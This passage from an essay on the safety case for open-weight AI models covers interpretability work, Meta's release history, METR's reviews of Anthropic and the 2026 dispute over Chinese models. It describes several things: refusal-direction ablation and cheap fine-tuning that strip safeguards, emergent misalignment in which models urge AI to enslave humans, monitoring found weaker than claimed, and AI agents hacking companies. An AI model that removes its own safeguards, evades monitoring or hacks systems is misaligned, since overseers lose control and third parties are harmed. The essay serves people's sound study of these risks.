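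MIRI was thus betting that a small group would make faster progress without outside criticism. In *2020 Updates and Strategy*, it reported that the research directions it had announced in 2018 had largely failed. This doesn't prove that secrecy was a mistake, since open research on hard problems can fail too. But MIRI had published so little of the work that outsiders could not learn much from the failure or tell whether they could have prevented it. In 2024 MIRI prioritized policy and public communication over technical research.

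Someone could consistently support both MIRI's decision and EleutherAI's, because MIRI wanted to protect ideas that nobody else had, while EleutherAI wanted to release a kind of model that several companies already had.

### What outside researchers found

The clearest successes of open weights are in interpretability. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, which a researcher who has the weights can read and change. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) compared the numbers open models produced for harmful and harmless requests. They used the average difference to find a "direction" for each model. When they removed this direction from the numbers, the models stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused even harmless ones. This worked in 13 open models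 with up to 72 billion parameters.

That finding matters for safety because it suggests that the training developers rely on to make models refuse may change very little inside them. Nobody could have discovered this by sending text to a company's server. The same finding can be used to remove the refusals from any model that people can download, so the paper helped both researchers and anyone who wanted a model that would not refuse. Developers could not repair this weakness in open models they had already released.

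A discovery about fine-tuning complicates the answer. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then included malicious advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were of this kind, compared with none of the original model's. Hardly anyone had expected such narrow training to have such a broad effect.

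Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in GPT-4o, a closed model, through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. They also found it in open models, but they didn't need the weights to discover it. The weights became more important when other researchers tried to explain the effect. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced it in open models with as few as half a billion parameters, and in some of them up to 40% of the answers were misaligned. They could then examine what the training had changed inside the models. OpenAI's own staff did something similar with GPT-4o. Much of what people want from open weights may therefore be available through generous access to closed models, but only while the company chooses to offer it.

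The closest equivalent to bug-hunting in Linux is the testing of safeguards. Several teams have published ways of making open models resist harmful fine-tuning. Other teams have usually defeated these defences within a few hundred steps of further training, according to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). (In each step, a program adjusts the model's weights after processing a small batch of text.) O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these were not consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered ones. Without outside testing, developers might have gone on trusting some of these defences.

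Nobody seems to have counted how much safety research uses open models. Researchers often choose an open model because it is free and will not change during an experiment, even when a closed one would work, so a count would be hard to interpret. But outsiders have no real alternative to open models for research that reads or alters a model's internals.

Researchers often need more than a model's weights. To study how training data affects a model, they need the data too, and ideally copies of the model from different stages of training. In 2023 EleutherAI published both with Pythia, a set of 16 models trained on public data in exactly the same order, with 154 saved versions of each. Few companies that release weights have also released all of this material.

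### Where the comparison with software fails

Raymond's idea that enough eyeballs make all bugs shallow was never entirely true of software. In 2014 researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, which a large share of the world's websites used to encrypt their traffic. The flaw had been in the public code for two years, but few people with the right skills had a reason to read it.

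AI now provides some of the missing outside scrutiny. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported them after auditing PHP with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would exploit the flaws before websites could install the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but there were no reports of mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

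The PHP case supports both sides. Human readers of the public code had not caught the flaws in time, and once the flaws were known, attackers could study the code as easily as defenders could. But the auditors could work on PHP because its code was open, and its developers could send a fix to everyone who used it. The result depended on whether websites installed the fix quickly enough.

Open-weight models lack several features that made this possible. An auditor of PHP can point to the faulty line, but weights have no readable lines, so an auditor of a model can't be sure of having found every fault. Researchers who do find a fault may not know how to correct it without causing others. The maker can train a better version, but copies of the old one will still work.

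A flaw in PHP threatens the people who run it, so they have every reason to install the fix. But if a model will help to make a weapon, the danger is to everyone else, and a person who downloaded it for that purpose will ignore the update, or turn off updates if the developer can send them automatically. Raymond's argument assumes that the people who find faults and the people who have the program want the same thing. That is generally true of accidents, such as a model giving a hospital wrong information about a drug, but not of deliberate misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe made a similar distinction when they suggested that publication helps more when the danger is a defect in the AI.

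Defenders can also benefit from a model that nobody else controls. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes how AI agents from OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open models, in July 2026. Hugging Face analysed the attack with an open model because its questions about the incident set off the security filters of closed ones. This is a good argument for open weights, but it concerns using a model rather than inspecting it, so it fits better with the counterbalance argument.

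### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

If nobody can repair a model after its release, developers need safeguards that users can't remove. Developers add most existing safeguards late in training, after the model has learned whatever was in its data. These safeguards suppress some of its knowledge, but a little more training restores it. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to prevent the model from learning that knowledge in the first place.

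O'Brien and colleagues wanted a language model that knew little about biological weapons but was otherwise normal. For safety, they tested its knowledge with fairly harmless questions about related biology, such as how certain viruses change. Their filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for terms on a list of suspicious words and passed any document with fewer than two of them, which cleared more than 90% of the text. A small AI model could then read the remaining documents and decide which to remove. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model. In the strictest version, they skipped the second stage and removed every document with two or more listed terms, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training.

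They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on the filtered text and some on all of it. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones. On the harder of two tests of the unwanted biology, the filtered models did no better than chance.

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) of the kind of scientific text they had removed. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best earlier protections. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles did not affect the filtered models, but it quickly disabled circuit breaking, one of the leading earlier protections. A company that adapted a model protected by circuit breaking to its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard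 without noticing.

This is the kind of research EleutherAI had hoped for in 2021. Several leading companies had mentioned filtering their training data, but none had explained exactly what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked. O'Brien and colleagues published their method and their models, so others can repeat the experiment. They withheld the documents they had filtered out because they didn't want to give anyone a ready-made collection of dangerous biology.

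A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. When the team included the relevant passage from a scientific paper with a question, the filtered models answered well, so a filtered model with web access may be able to look up what it never learned. Circuit breaking helped, and combining it with filtering worked better than either method alone. But none of the defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the passage.

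Ten thousand steps is also not very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and an attacker who can do that can easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues thought good training text might be harder to get than computing power, since other researchers had spent more than $200,000 creating the biology data and tests they used. That expense could stop an amateur, but not the well-funded attacker Wallace and colleagues had in mind when they tested gpt-oss. *Media Monitor* also mentions a later study that found no current approach withstands every kind of tampering.

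Filtering probably won't work against every danger. Making a particular virus requires precise facts that appear in few documents, and a developer can remove those. But a model needs no special knowledge to be abusive or deceitful, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn to avoid it. Hacking seems harder to filter than biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. The results also may not apply to the best models, because the ones in this experiment were small and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts by itself.

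### Scrutiny without the weights

Outsiders with open weights can run any experiment they like and publish the results, but the models they study are usually some months behind the best ones. The main alternative is for a company to show confidential information about its leading models to a few trusted reviewers. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in the autumn of 2026 with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI.

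Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a long section on misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that conclusion for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

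Jurkovic and colleagues thought that Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. After seeing examples withheld from the public report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have reached the same conclusion about the overall risk but put too much trust in the monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

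Publishing Claude's weights would not have revealed this. Monitoring is something a company does with its models, so outsiders can judge it only if they see the company's records. Bostrom had treated openness about safety techniques and openness about code as separate matters, and the difference matters here because a company could release every model it makes and still hide how carelessly it uses them.

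In November METR published two more reviews, this time with much greater access, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had said publicly that the speedup was considerable but less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's report gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low in July, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

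The public can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". As with OpenAI's silence about how it built GPT-4, the motive could be safety, business or both. But METR negotiated the right to say when Anthropic had removed something and whether METR's findings depended on it, so readers know roughly what is missing.

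Private review gave a few experts a better view of the most powerful models than any outsider could get from open weights, and they used it to correct Anthropic's public account. But it let far fewer people examine a model than open release would. Anthropic chose the reviewers, and readers who doubt METR's judgement cannot repeat its work the way they could repeat a study of an open model.

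## Meta's safety case for open models and its revision, 2023 to 2026

When Facebook gave away its neural-network software in 2015, it did not mention safety. By 2024 the company had renamed itself Meta, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had become the most prominent person arguing that openness makes AI safer, an argument OpenAI had largely dropped by then. Meta was also giving away much more than OpenAI had promised to, by releasing the weights of models close to the best in the world.

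### LLaMA and Llama 2

Meta began more cautiously. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The 13-billion-parameter version did better than GPT-3 on most tests, though it was less than a tenth of the size. Meta published a paper but sent the weights only to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, so anyone could download them.

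Within weeks, hobbyists had the smallest version running on laptops, and a team at Stanford had fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600. In June two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg that Meta should have known the model would spread. They had a point, because sharing weights with selected researchers, one of the compromises that Brundage and colleagues had discussed in 2018, works only if every recipient keeps the file private. The leak also helped Meta, since thousands of programmers were soon improving software built around its model.

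Meta dropped the vetting with Llama 2, which it released on 18 July 2023 for research and commercial use. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission, a condition that affected only a few of its largest rivals. Meta now said that openness was safer, because outside developers could stress-test the models and help solve problems quickly. It had also trained the chat versions to refuse harmful requests. Gade, Lermen and colleagues soon showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could undo this training in the 13-billion-parameter version for less than $200, without harming the model's general abilities.

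### Zuckerberg's letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion parameters and rivalled the leading closed models on many tests. In an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Zuckerberg divided the possible harms into unintentional ones, such as a chatbot giving bad health advice, and intentional ones, where somebody uses a model to hurt people.

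Zuckerberg expected open models to cause less unintentional harm because anyone can examine them, and he cited the security record of open-source software. Hibbard and Goertzel had made much the same many-eyes argument, which is strongest for accidents such as bad health advice. But Zuckerberg also counted AI that copies itself, or harms humanity in pursuing a goal, as unintentional harm. If a downloaded model started to do that, outsiders might find the fault quickly, but Meta could not switch off the copies. Meta also withheld the training data, which made the model's faults harder to trace.

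Zuckerberg addressed intentional harm with a new version of the counterbalance argument. He expected large institutions to contain small ones, whereas Altman had expected the many good people to contain the few bad ones. Zuckerberg reasoned that if everyone has models of a similar generation, governments and companies with more computing power can check bad actors who have less. He pointed to Meta's social networks, where the company's AI systems stop attackers who use weaker ones.

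This version is an improvement because it doesn't depend on most people being good. But a social network is unusually easy to defend, because Meta can see what people post in public and delete it. Nobody can monitor every private laboratory where someone might make a virus. The argument is also a strange one for openness, because a government with more computers than a criminal would be even safer if the criminal had no good model at all. Openness mainly helps defenders who would otherwise have no good model, such as hospitals that can't afford a closed one or aren't allowed to send it patients' records.

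Zuckerberg also argued that openness would keep power from concentrating in a small number of companies, which is nearly the same power-distribution argument that Musk and Altman made to Levy. It is stronger for weights than it was for the papers and code of 2015. Zuckerberg extended it to states. Some Americans wanted to close the leading models to keep them from China, and he replied that this would fail because spies could steal a model that fits on a thumb drive. He argued that closed development would therefore leave the best AI with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups missed out. He was probably right that most AI companies had weak security in 2024. But theft takes skill and may fail, and a stolen model doesn't automatically reach every criminal and every other government.

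In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything, and would hold a model back if its abilities changed so much that release seemed irresponsible. By Bostrom's reasoning, openness that a company can end whenever it likes gives little protection against that company. People who had built products on Llama could keep the version they had, but depended on Meta for a better one.

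Zuckerberg was unusually frank in the letter about Meta's commercial interests. He complained that Apple had taxed Meta and restricted what it could build for the iPhone, and he didn't want to depend similarly on a competitor's closed AI. If Llama became an industry standard, other companies would improve the tools and chips that Meta used. Meta had already saved billions of dollars by publishing its designs for servers and data centres, which suppliers then adopted. He also thought competition was so intense that giving away any one model would reduce Meta's lead only slightly. He wrote that Meta's business was not selling access to AI models, so a free release would not undercut its revenue the way it would undercut OpenAI's.

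Meta could therefore be open at little cost in 2024, but openness would become more expensive if it ever started selling access to its models. This doesn't make his safety arguments wrong.

### The research debate, 2023 to 2024

Researchers were already debating the release of weights before the letter. In September 2023 Elizabeth Seger, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and colleagues published *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. They expected some future models to be too dangerous to release, at least at first, and asked whether society could get the benefits of openness in other ways.

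They considered three benefits: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. To get outside evaluation, a developer can give vetted researchers deep access to a model, pay outsiders to find its faults or release it in stages. To speed up progress, it can set aside money and computing power for safety research and projects the market neglects. To spread control, it can share its profits and let representative groups of citizens help decide how its models should behave.

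Seger and colleagues' substitutes for open release are most convincing as a way to evaluate models, as METR's reviews of Anthropic later showed. They are much weaker as a way to share control, because a company can hold a citizens' assembly and then ignore it, while someone who has the weights can act without the company's agreement. Whether the proposal is enough therefore depends on which benefit a person cares about most, and Zuckerberg cared a great deal about control.

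Supporters of openness answered a month later. On 31 October 2023, the day before governments met for the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published a *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng were among those who signed it. The signatories accepted that people could abuse open models but said that people could abuse closed ones too, and that public access and scrutiny generally make technology safer. They called it "naive at best, dangerous at worst" to think that only tight proprietary control could protect society. They also feared that hasty regulation would concentrate power.

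The two groups disagreed less than this language suggests. Seger and colleagues did not want to close every model, and the signatories asked for a range of approaches "from open source to open science" but did not say that developers should release every model. Neither document gave a method for deciding whether to release a particular model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a method in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, which had 25 authors. They thought that people were arguing past one another because most studies of misuse had not compared open models with what attackers could already use. Their framework for measuring marginal risk has six steps. Here they are applied to one of their own examples, an attacker who uses an open model to find unknown flaws in software, as things stood in early 2024:

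1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst says who would attack, how and with what resources. In this case, a criminal gang scans widely used programs for flaws and uses them to break into companies.
2. **Assess the existing risk.** Attackers already had automatic tools, such as "fuzzers", which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until it crashes.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Software companies used the same tools on their own code, paid outsiders to report flaws and sent repairs to their customers.
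4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** There was little sign that open models let attackers find flaws that they would otherwise have missed.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the added risk.** Defenders could run the same models on their own code, and could start before an attacker did.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The result depends on companies installing repairs promptly and on models not suddenly becoming much better at hacking.

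Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. For fake sexual images of real people, however, they judged it considerable, because open image models had made these much cheaper and easier to produce and the available defences were poor. The framework can therefore count against a release as well as for one. Zuckerberg used only part of it when he proposed in his letter to compare what a model can do with what a search engine can find, which covers the existing risk but leaves out how hard the new harm is to stop.

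The answer for software flaws has since become less reassuring. By October 2026 security researchers using closed models had found critical flaws in PHP, and the best open models were only months behind closed ones. The assumption in the sixth step no longer held, and an assessment would now find considerable evidence at the fourth. Defenders can still use the same models, but they have to act faster. Marginal risk therefore needs to be reassessed as models improve, even though a developer cannot take back weights it has already released.

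On 30 July 2024, a week after Zuckerberg's letter, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, having gathered comments from OpenAI and others. The report also looked at marginal risks and benefits, and found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions permanently. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs and be ready to act. This cautious conclusion was reasonable given what people knew in 2024. It gave Meta political cover to continue releasing open weights, but the report did not find that they were safe.

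### The revision of July 2025

Meta set a formal limit on model releases before the tone of Zuckerberg's statements changed. In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, Meta said it would not release a model that significantly helped someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack, unless it could first reduce the risk. This was consistent with Zuckerberg's 2024 letter, in which he had promised to test models before releasing them.

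Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025, but they disappointed many developers, and it delayed the largest model, Behemoth. In June it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and recruited researchers at great expense. The New York Times reported in July that senior members of the new lab had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model instead.

In *Personal Superintelligence*, a short statement dated 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves and that superintelligence was now in sight. He still wanted to share its benefits "as broadly as possible", but warned that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He did not name these concerns or say what would make a model too dangerous to release.

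This resembles OpenAI's shift in wording between 2015 and 2018, from sharing AI to sharing its benefits. Zuckerberg gave investors another reason the same day. He said that his thinking had not changed much and that Meta had never released everything. But he said the largest models were becoming impractical for most outsiders to run, and that Meta wondered whether sharing them would mainly help its competitors. In 2024 he had told developers that worries about giving away an advantage missed the bigger picture.

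### What Meta opened and kept closed in 2026

Meta then released no open language model for more than a year. Its new flagship series, Muse Spark, was proprietary. On 10 August 2026 the company released the weights of a much smaller model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Until October | Muse Spark series | Closed |
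| 10 August | Muse Glimmer (30 billion parameters) | Open weights, with few restrictions on use |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Through Meta's paid service for developers |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (816 billion parameters) | Open weights, with some commercial limits |

Muse Glimmer can run on a home computer with a single graphics card. Meta trained it on data that Muse Spark generated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), so users received some of what the closed model had learned but not the model itself. *Meta launches open AI model* (Davison, 2026) described Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence as permissive, and it is looser than Llama's was.

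Muse Spark Open was a more serious release. It is a version of Muse Spark 1.2, judging by the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). It uses only 42 billion of its parameters at a time and can run on two powerful desktop computers. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presented it as a model for long programming tasks and for agents.

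Three days earlier, *Muse Wonder* (2026) had announced what Meta called its most capable models, which the company offered through its own servers. Muse Wonder's weights cannot have been public, because then Muse Spark Open would not have been the most capable American open-weight model. Meta was now giving away a strong model and keeping a stronger one to sell, much as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

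The safety case for Muse Spark Open was brief. Meta had given the model extra safety training because its weights would be open, and had tested it for the most severe risks. Meta said the model met the thresholds for release. It put detailed results in a separate document and released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon". Extra safety training is a weak protection once people have the weights, as the *BadLlama* experiment had shown three years before.

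### The reasons given and the reasons reported

Zuckerberg explained the return to open models in *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay he published with Muse Glimmer. He called balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argued that trusting an absolute power to provide for humanity had not led to safe outcomes in the past, and that Meta should therefore distribute superintelligence widely and let each person direct it. He told Axios (*Zuckerberg*, 2026) that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing.

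The power-distribution argument had therefore returned, in terms Musk could have used in 2015. But much of what Zuckerberg promised was access to Meta's services. Billions of people would get a free AI agent, and those who wanted more computing power would bid for it in an auction. Meta would keep control of the AI, as OpenAI did with its free service, and Meta's best models did not have open weights.

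Zuckerberg also announced a check on Meta's decisions. Axios reported that the company's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. Altman had privately planned a similar rule for OpenAI in 2015. However, Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he has the final say over who sits on the board. This is a large gap in the plan for someone whose main fear is that too few people will control AI.

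Others saw commercial motives. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint thought there was "insatiable demand" for open models that weren't Chinese, which Meta could meet because most of its American competitors kept their models closed (quoted in Sunil, 2026, *Meta to release new AI model's weights*). He added that small models on people's own devices would help Meta compete with Google and Microsoft, because they avoid the cost of running everything in data centres.

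Critics also disputed the safety argument itself. Days before the essay appeared, one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, asked why Meta thought it or anyone else could control something far more capable. Alexander raised the same objection in 2015, but critics could now cite an actual incident.

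Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that people need open AI, partly to protect voting and benefits systems from hackers who use AI. But he told Chan and Ortutay that only Meta would gain if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones, and that he wanted as much competition as possible. Bostrom's worry about shared flaws is another reason to want competition, since if everyone used Meta's models, they would all be running the same few models.

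### What explains the change

New evidence explains very little of Meta's changes in position. Zuckerberg cited no harm from the Llama models when he became more cautious in July 2025, and no new finding that open weights were safe when he returned to them in 2026. If anything, there was more evidence of risk by then, since AI models had begun to break into real companies' computer systems.

Growing capabilities explain what Zuckerberg said in 2025 better than they explain what Meta did. He had said in 2024 that he would hold back a model if its abilities changed enough, and his warning about superintelligence fits that. But Meta was behind its main rivals in 2025, and in October 2026 it gave away Muse Spark Open, a model built for long, independent work, just when such work had become more dangerous. Meta could have made a serious argument that the model added little risk because strong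 Chinese models were already available to download, but it did not do so in the announcement.

Business interest fits the timing best. Meta became wary of sharing when it was spending heavily to catch up and feared helping its competitors. By 2026 it was selling access to its models, so one of the main reasons openness had cost it so little in 2024 no longer applied. It opened Muse Spark 1.2 three days after it had something better to sell, and while developers were turning to free models from China.

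Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power may still be sincere. He expressed it in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and it gives him a reason to prefer open models whenever Meta can afford to release them. But he also held it throughout the year in which Meta released no open models, so it cannot explain why the company closed its models or when it opened them again.

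## The 2026 dispute over Chinese open-weight models

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched the language model Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. OpenAI had used its predecessor, Kimi K2, among other models, to judge how much danger gpt-oss would add. Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to worry Silicon Valley, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Moonshot acknowledged that the model "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", according to Lawfare.

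Within days, the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Most large American AI companies, including OpenAI, responded by defending open weights, partly on safety grounds.

### Why a ban was under discussion

The proposed ban would have stopped American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) noted one complaint against these models, that their makers had copied American systems. The usual method is distillation, training one model on the output of another, which costs much less than developing a model from scratch. But Lawfare reported that Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance.

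American laboratories also had a lot of money at stake. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, August 2026) said that Kimi K3 and a newer Chinese model, GLM-5.3, could do many of the programming tasks that had raised Anthropic's annualised revenue to more than $65 billion. If cheap open models stay nearly as good as closed ones, closed models will be hard to sell at a high profit. Lawfare repeated a claim by an unnamed source close to the administration that leading laboratories or their allies lobbied for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months.

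On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) grouped the two companies as critics of open models and pointed out that both would benefit from greater scrutiny of those models. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could protect the largest companies from competition. Hibbard had used the same term in 2016, but he was worried about companies that kept their AI secret.

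### The industry letter

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said on 21 July that the United States should not ban Chinese open models (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Three days later he used his first post on X to share an open letter, writing that open models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). None of the 25 companies that had signed it sold access to a leading closed model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. Google and OpenAI joined over the weekend. By 2 August there were 235 signatories, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credited Microsoft with organising the effort.

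Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is mostly about economics. With open weights, a start-up can build on an advanced model without training one, and a customer can avoid depending on a single supplier. The signatories thought that America would lead in AI by spreading it through factories, hospitals and schools, and that spreading it mattered more than having the best model.

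They devoted two paragraphs to safety, in which they restated three of the older arguments for openness:

- **Power distribution.** Closed models put critical technology "in the hands of a few providers" and create single points of failure. Altman had used almost the same words in a draft of OpenAI's 2015 announcement.
- **Counterbalance.** Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models "with comparable capabilities". Brockman had set almost the same condition in 2016. The letter applies it only to cybersecurity, where it is most plausible.
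- **Many eyes.** A broad community can examine open models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, as programmers do with open-source software. The signatories did not address the problem that nobody can repair the copies people have already downloaded.

The signatories acknowledged that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they wanted protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". These positions are hard to reconcile, because by the time anyone demonstrates a harm, the model that caused it will be on thousands of private machines. Their best reply is that a government that acts on imagined harms will also ban many harmless models, as the fears about GPT-2 suggest.

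The signatories ask a good deal of the government in the letter but do not commit to releasing anything themselves. Google and OpenAI could therefore sign and keep their best models closed. Nvidia had a more direct interest. As The State of AI pointed out, thousands of companies running their own models would buy more chips than a few large providers. Microsoft sells access to both open and closed models. Other signatories, such as EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation, had much less to gain financially.

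### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Anthropic was the only leading American laboratory to decline to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had co-written OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 before helping to found Anthropic. Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

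Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or extreme repression. He thought it irrelevant whether such a government published its models, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given only to the army and the security services. Musk had also worried about China in 2017, but he feared that it would take OpenAI's work.

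Amodei's second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models themselves would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights could increase these risks because developers can't monitor use, enforce safeguards or withdraw the model. But a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

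Amodei proposed three other measures. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and crack down on smuggling. It should also act against industrial-scale distillation, which in his view brings Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. Finally, all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Testing would be effective only if it were global, so China would have to take part. Amodei thought it might, at least on biological weapons, because they would endanger China too.

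He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control, but he did not agree that open weights "necessarily" make safeguards easier to develop or that broad access "necessarily" helps defenders more than attackers. His wording was slightly unfair, because the signatories had written only that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety. But they had described what defenders gain from open models without comparing it with what attackers gain, and that comparison is the central issue in the dispute.

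Amodei's example was biology. An attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing, making and distributing a vaccine takes years even when a government spends heavily on it. Altman argued that good people outnumber bad ones, but that doesn't help much if the good people need years to respond.

All three of Amodei's measures would also help Anthropic commercially. The first two would slow the Chinese companies that undercut its prices. The third involves safety tests, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one, although Amodei would exempt less capable models such as those from start-ups and universities. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly at a valuation of a trillion dollars. But he had set out both fears in an essay six months earlier, before Kimi K3 existed,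 and he opposed the measure that would have protected American companies most directly.

### How far open models trail in hacking

In July the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public estimate of the lag between open and closed models in cybersecurity. AISI measures the lag by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a new open one and counting the months between their releases. It used two kinds of test.

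The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a website. Eighteen suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed an expert with at least ten years' security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The second kind was a simulated computer network that the model had to attack from beginning to end. The main example, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model tried it ten times.

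| Open-weight model | Test | Performed about as well as | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Short tasks | Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Anthropic's Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

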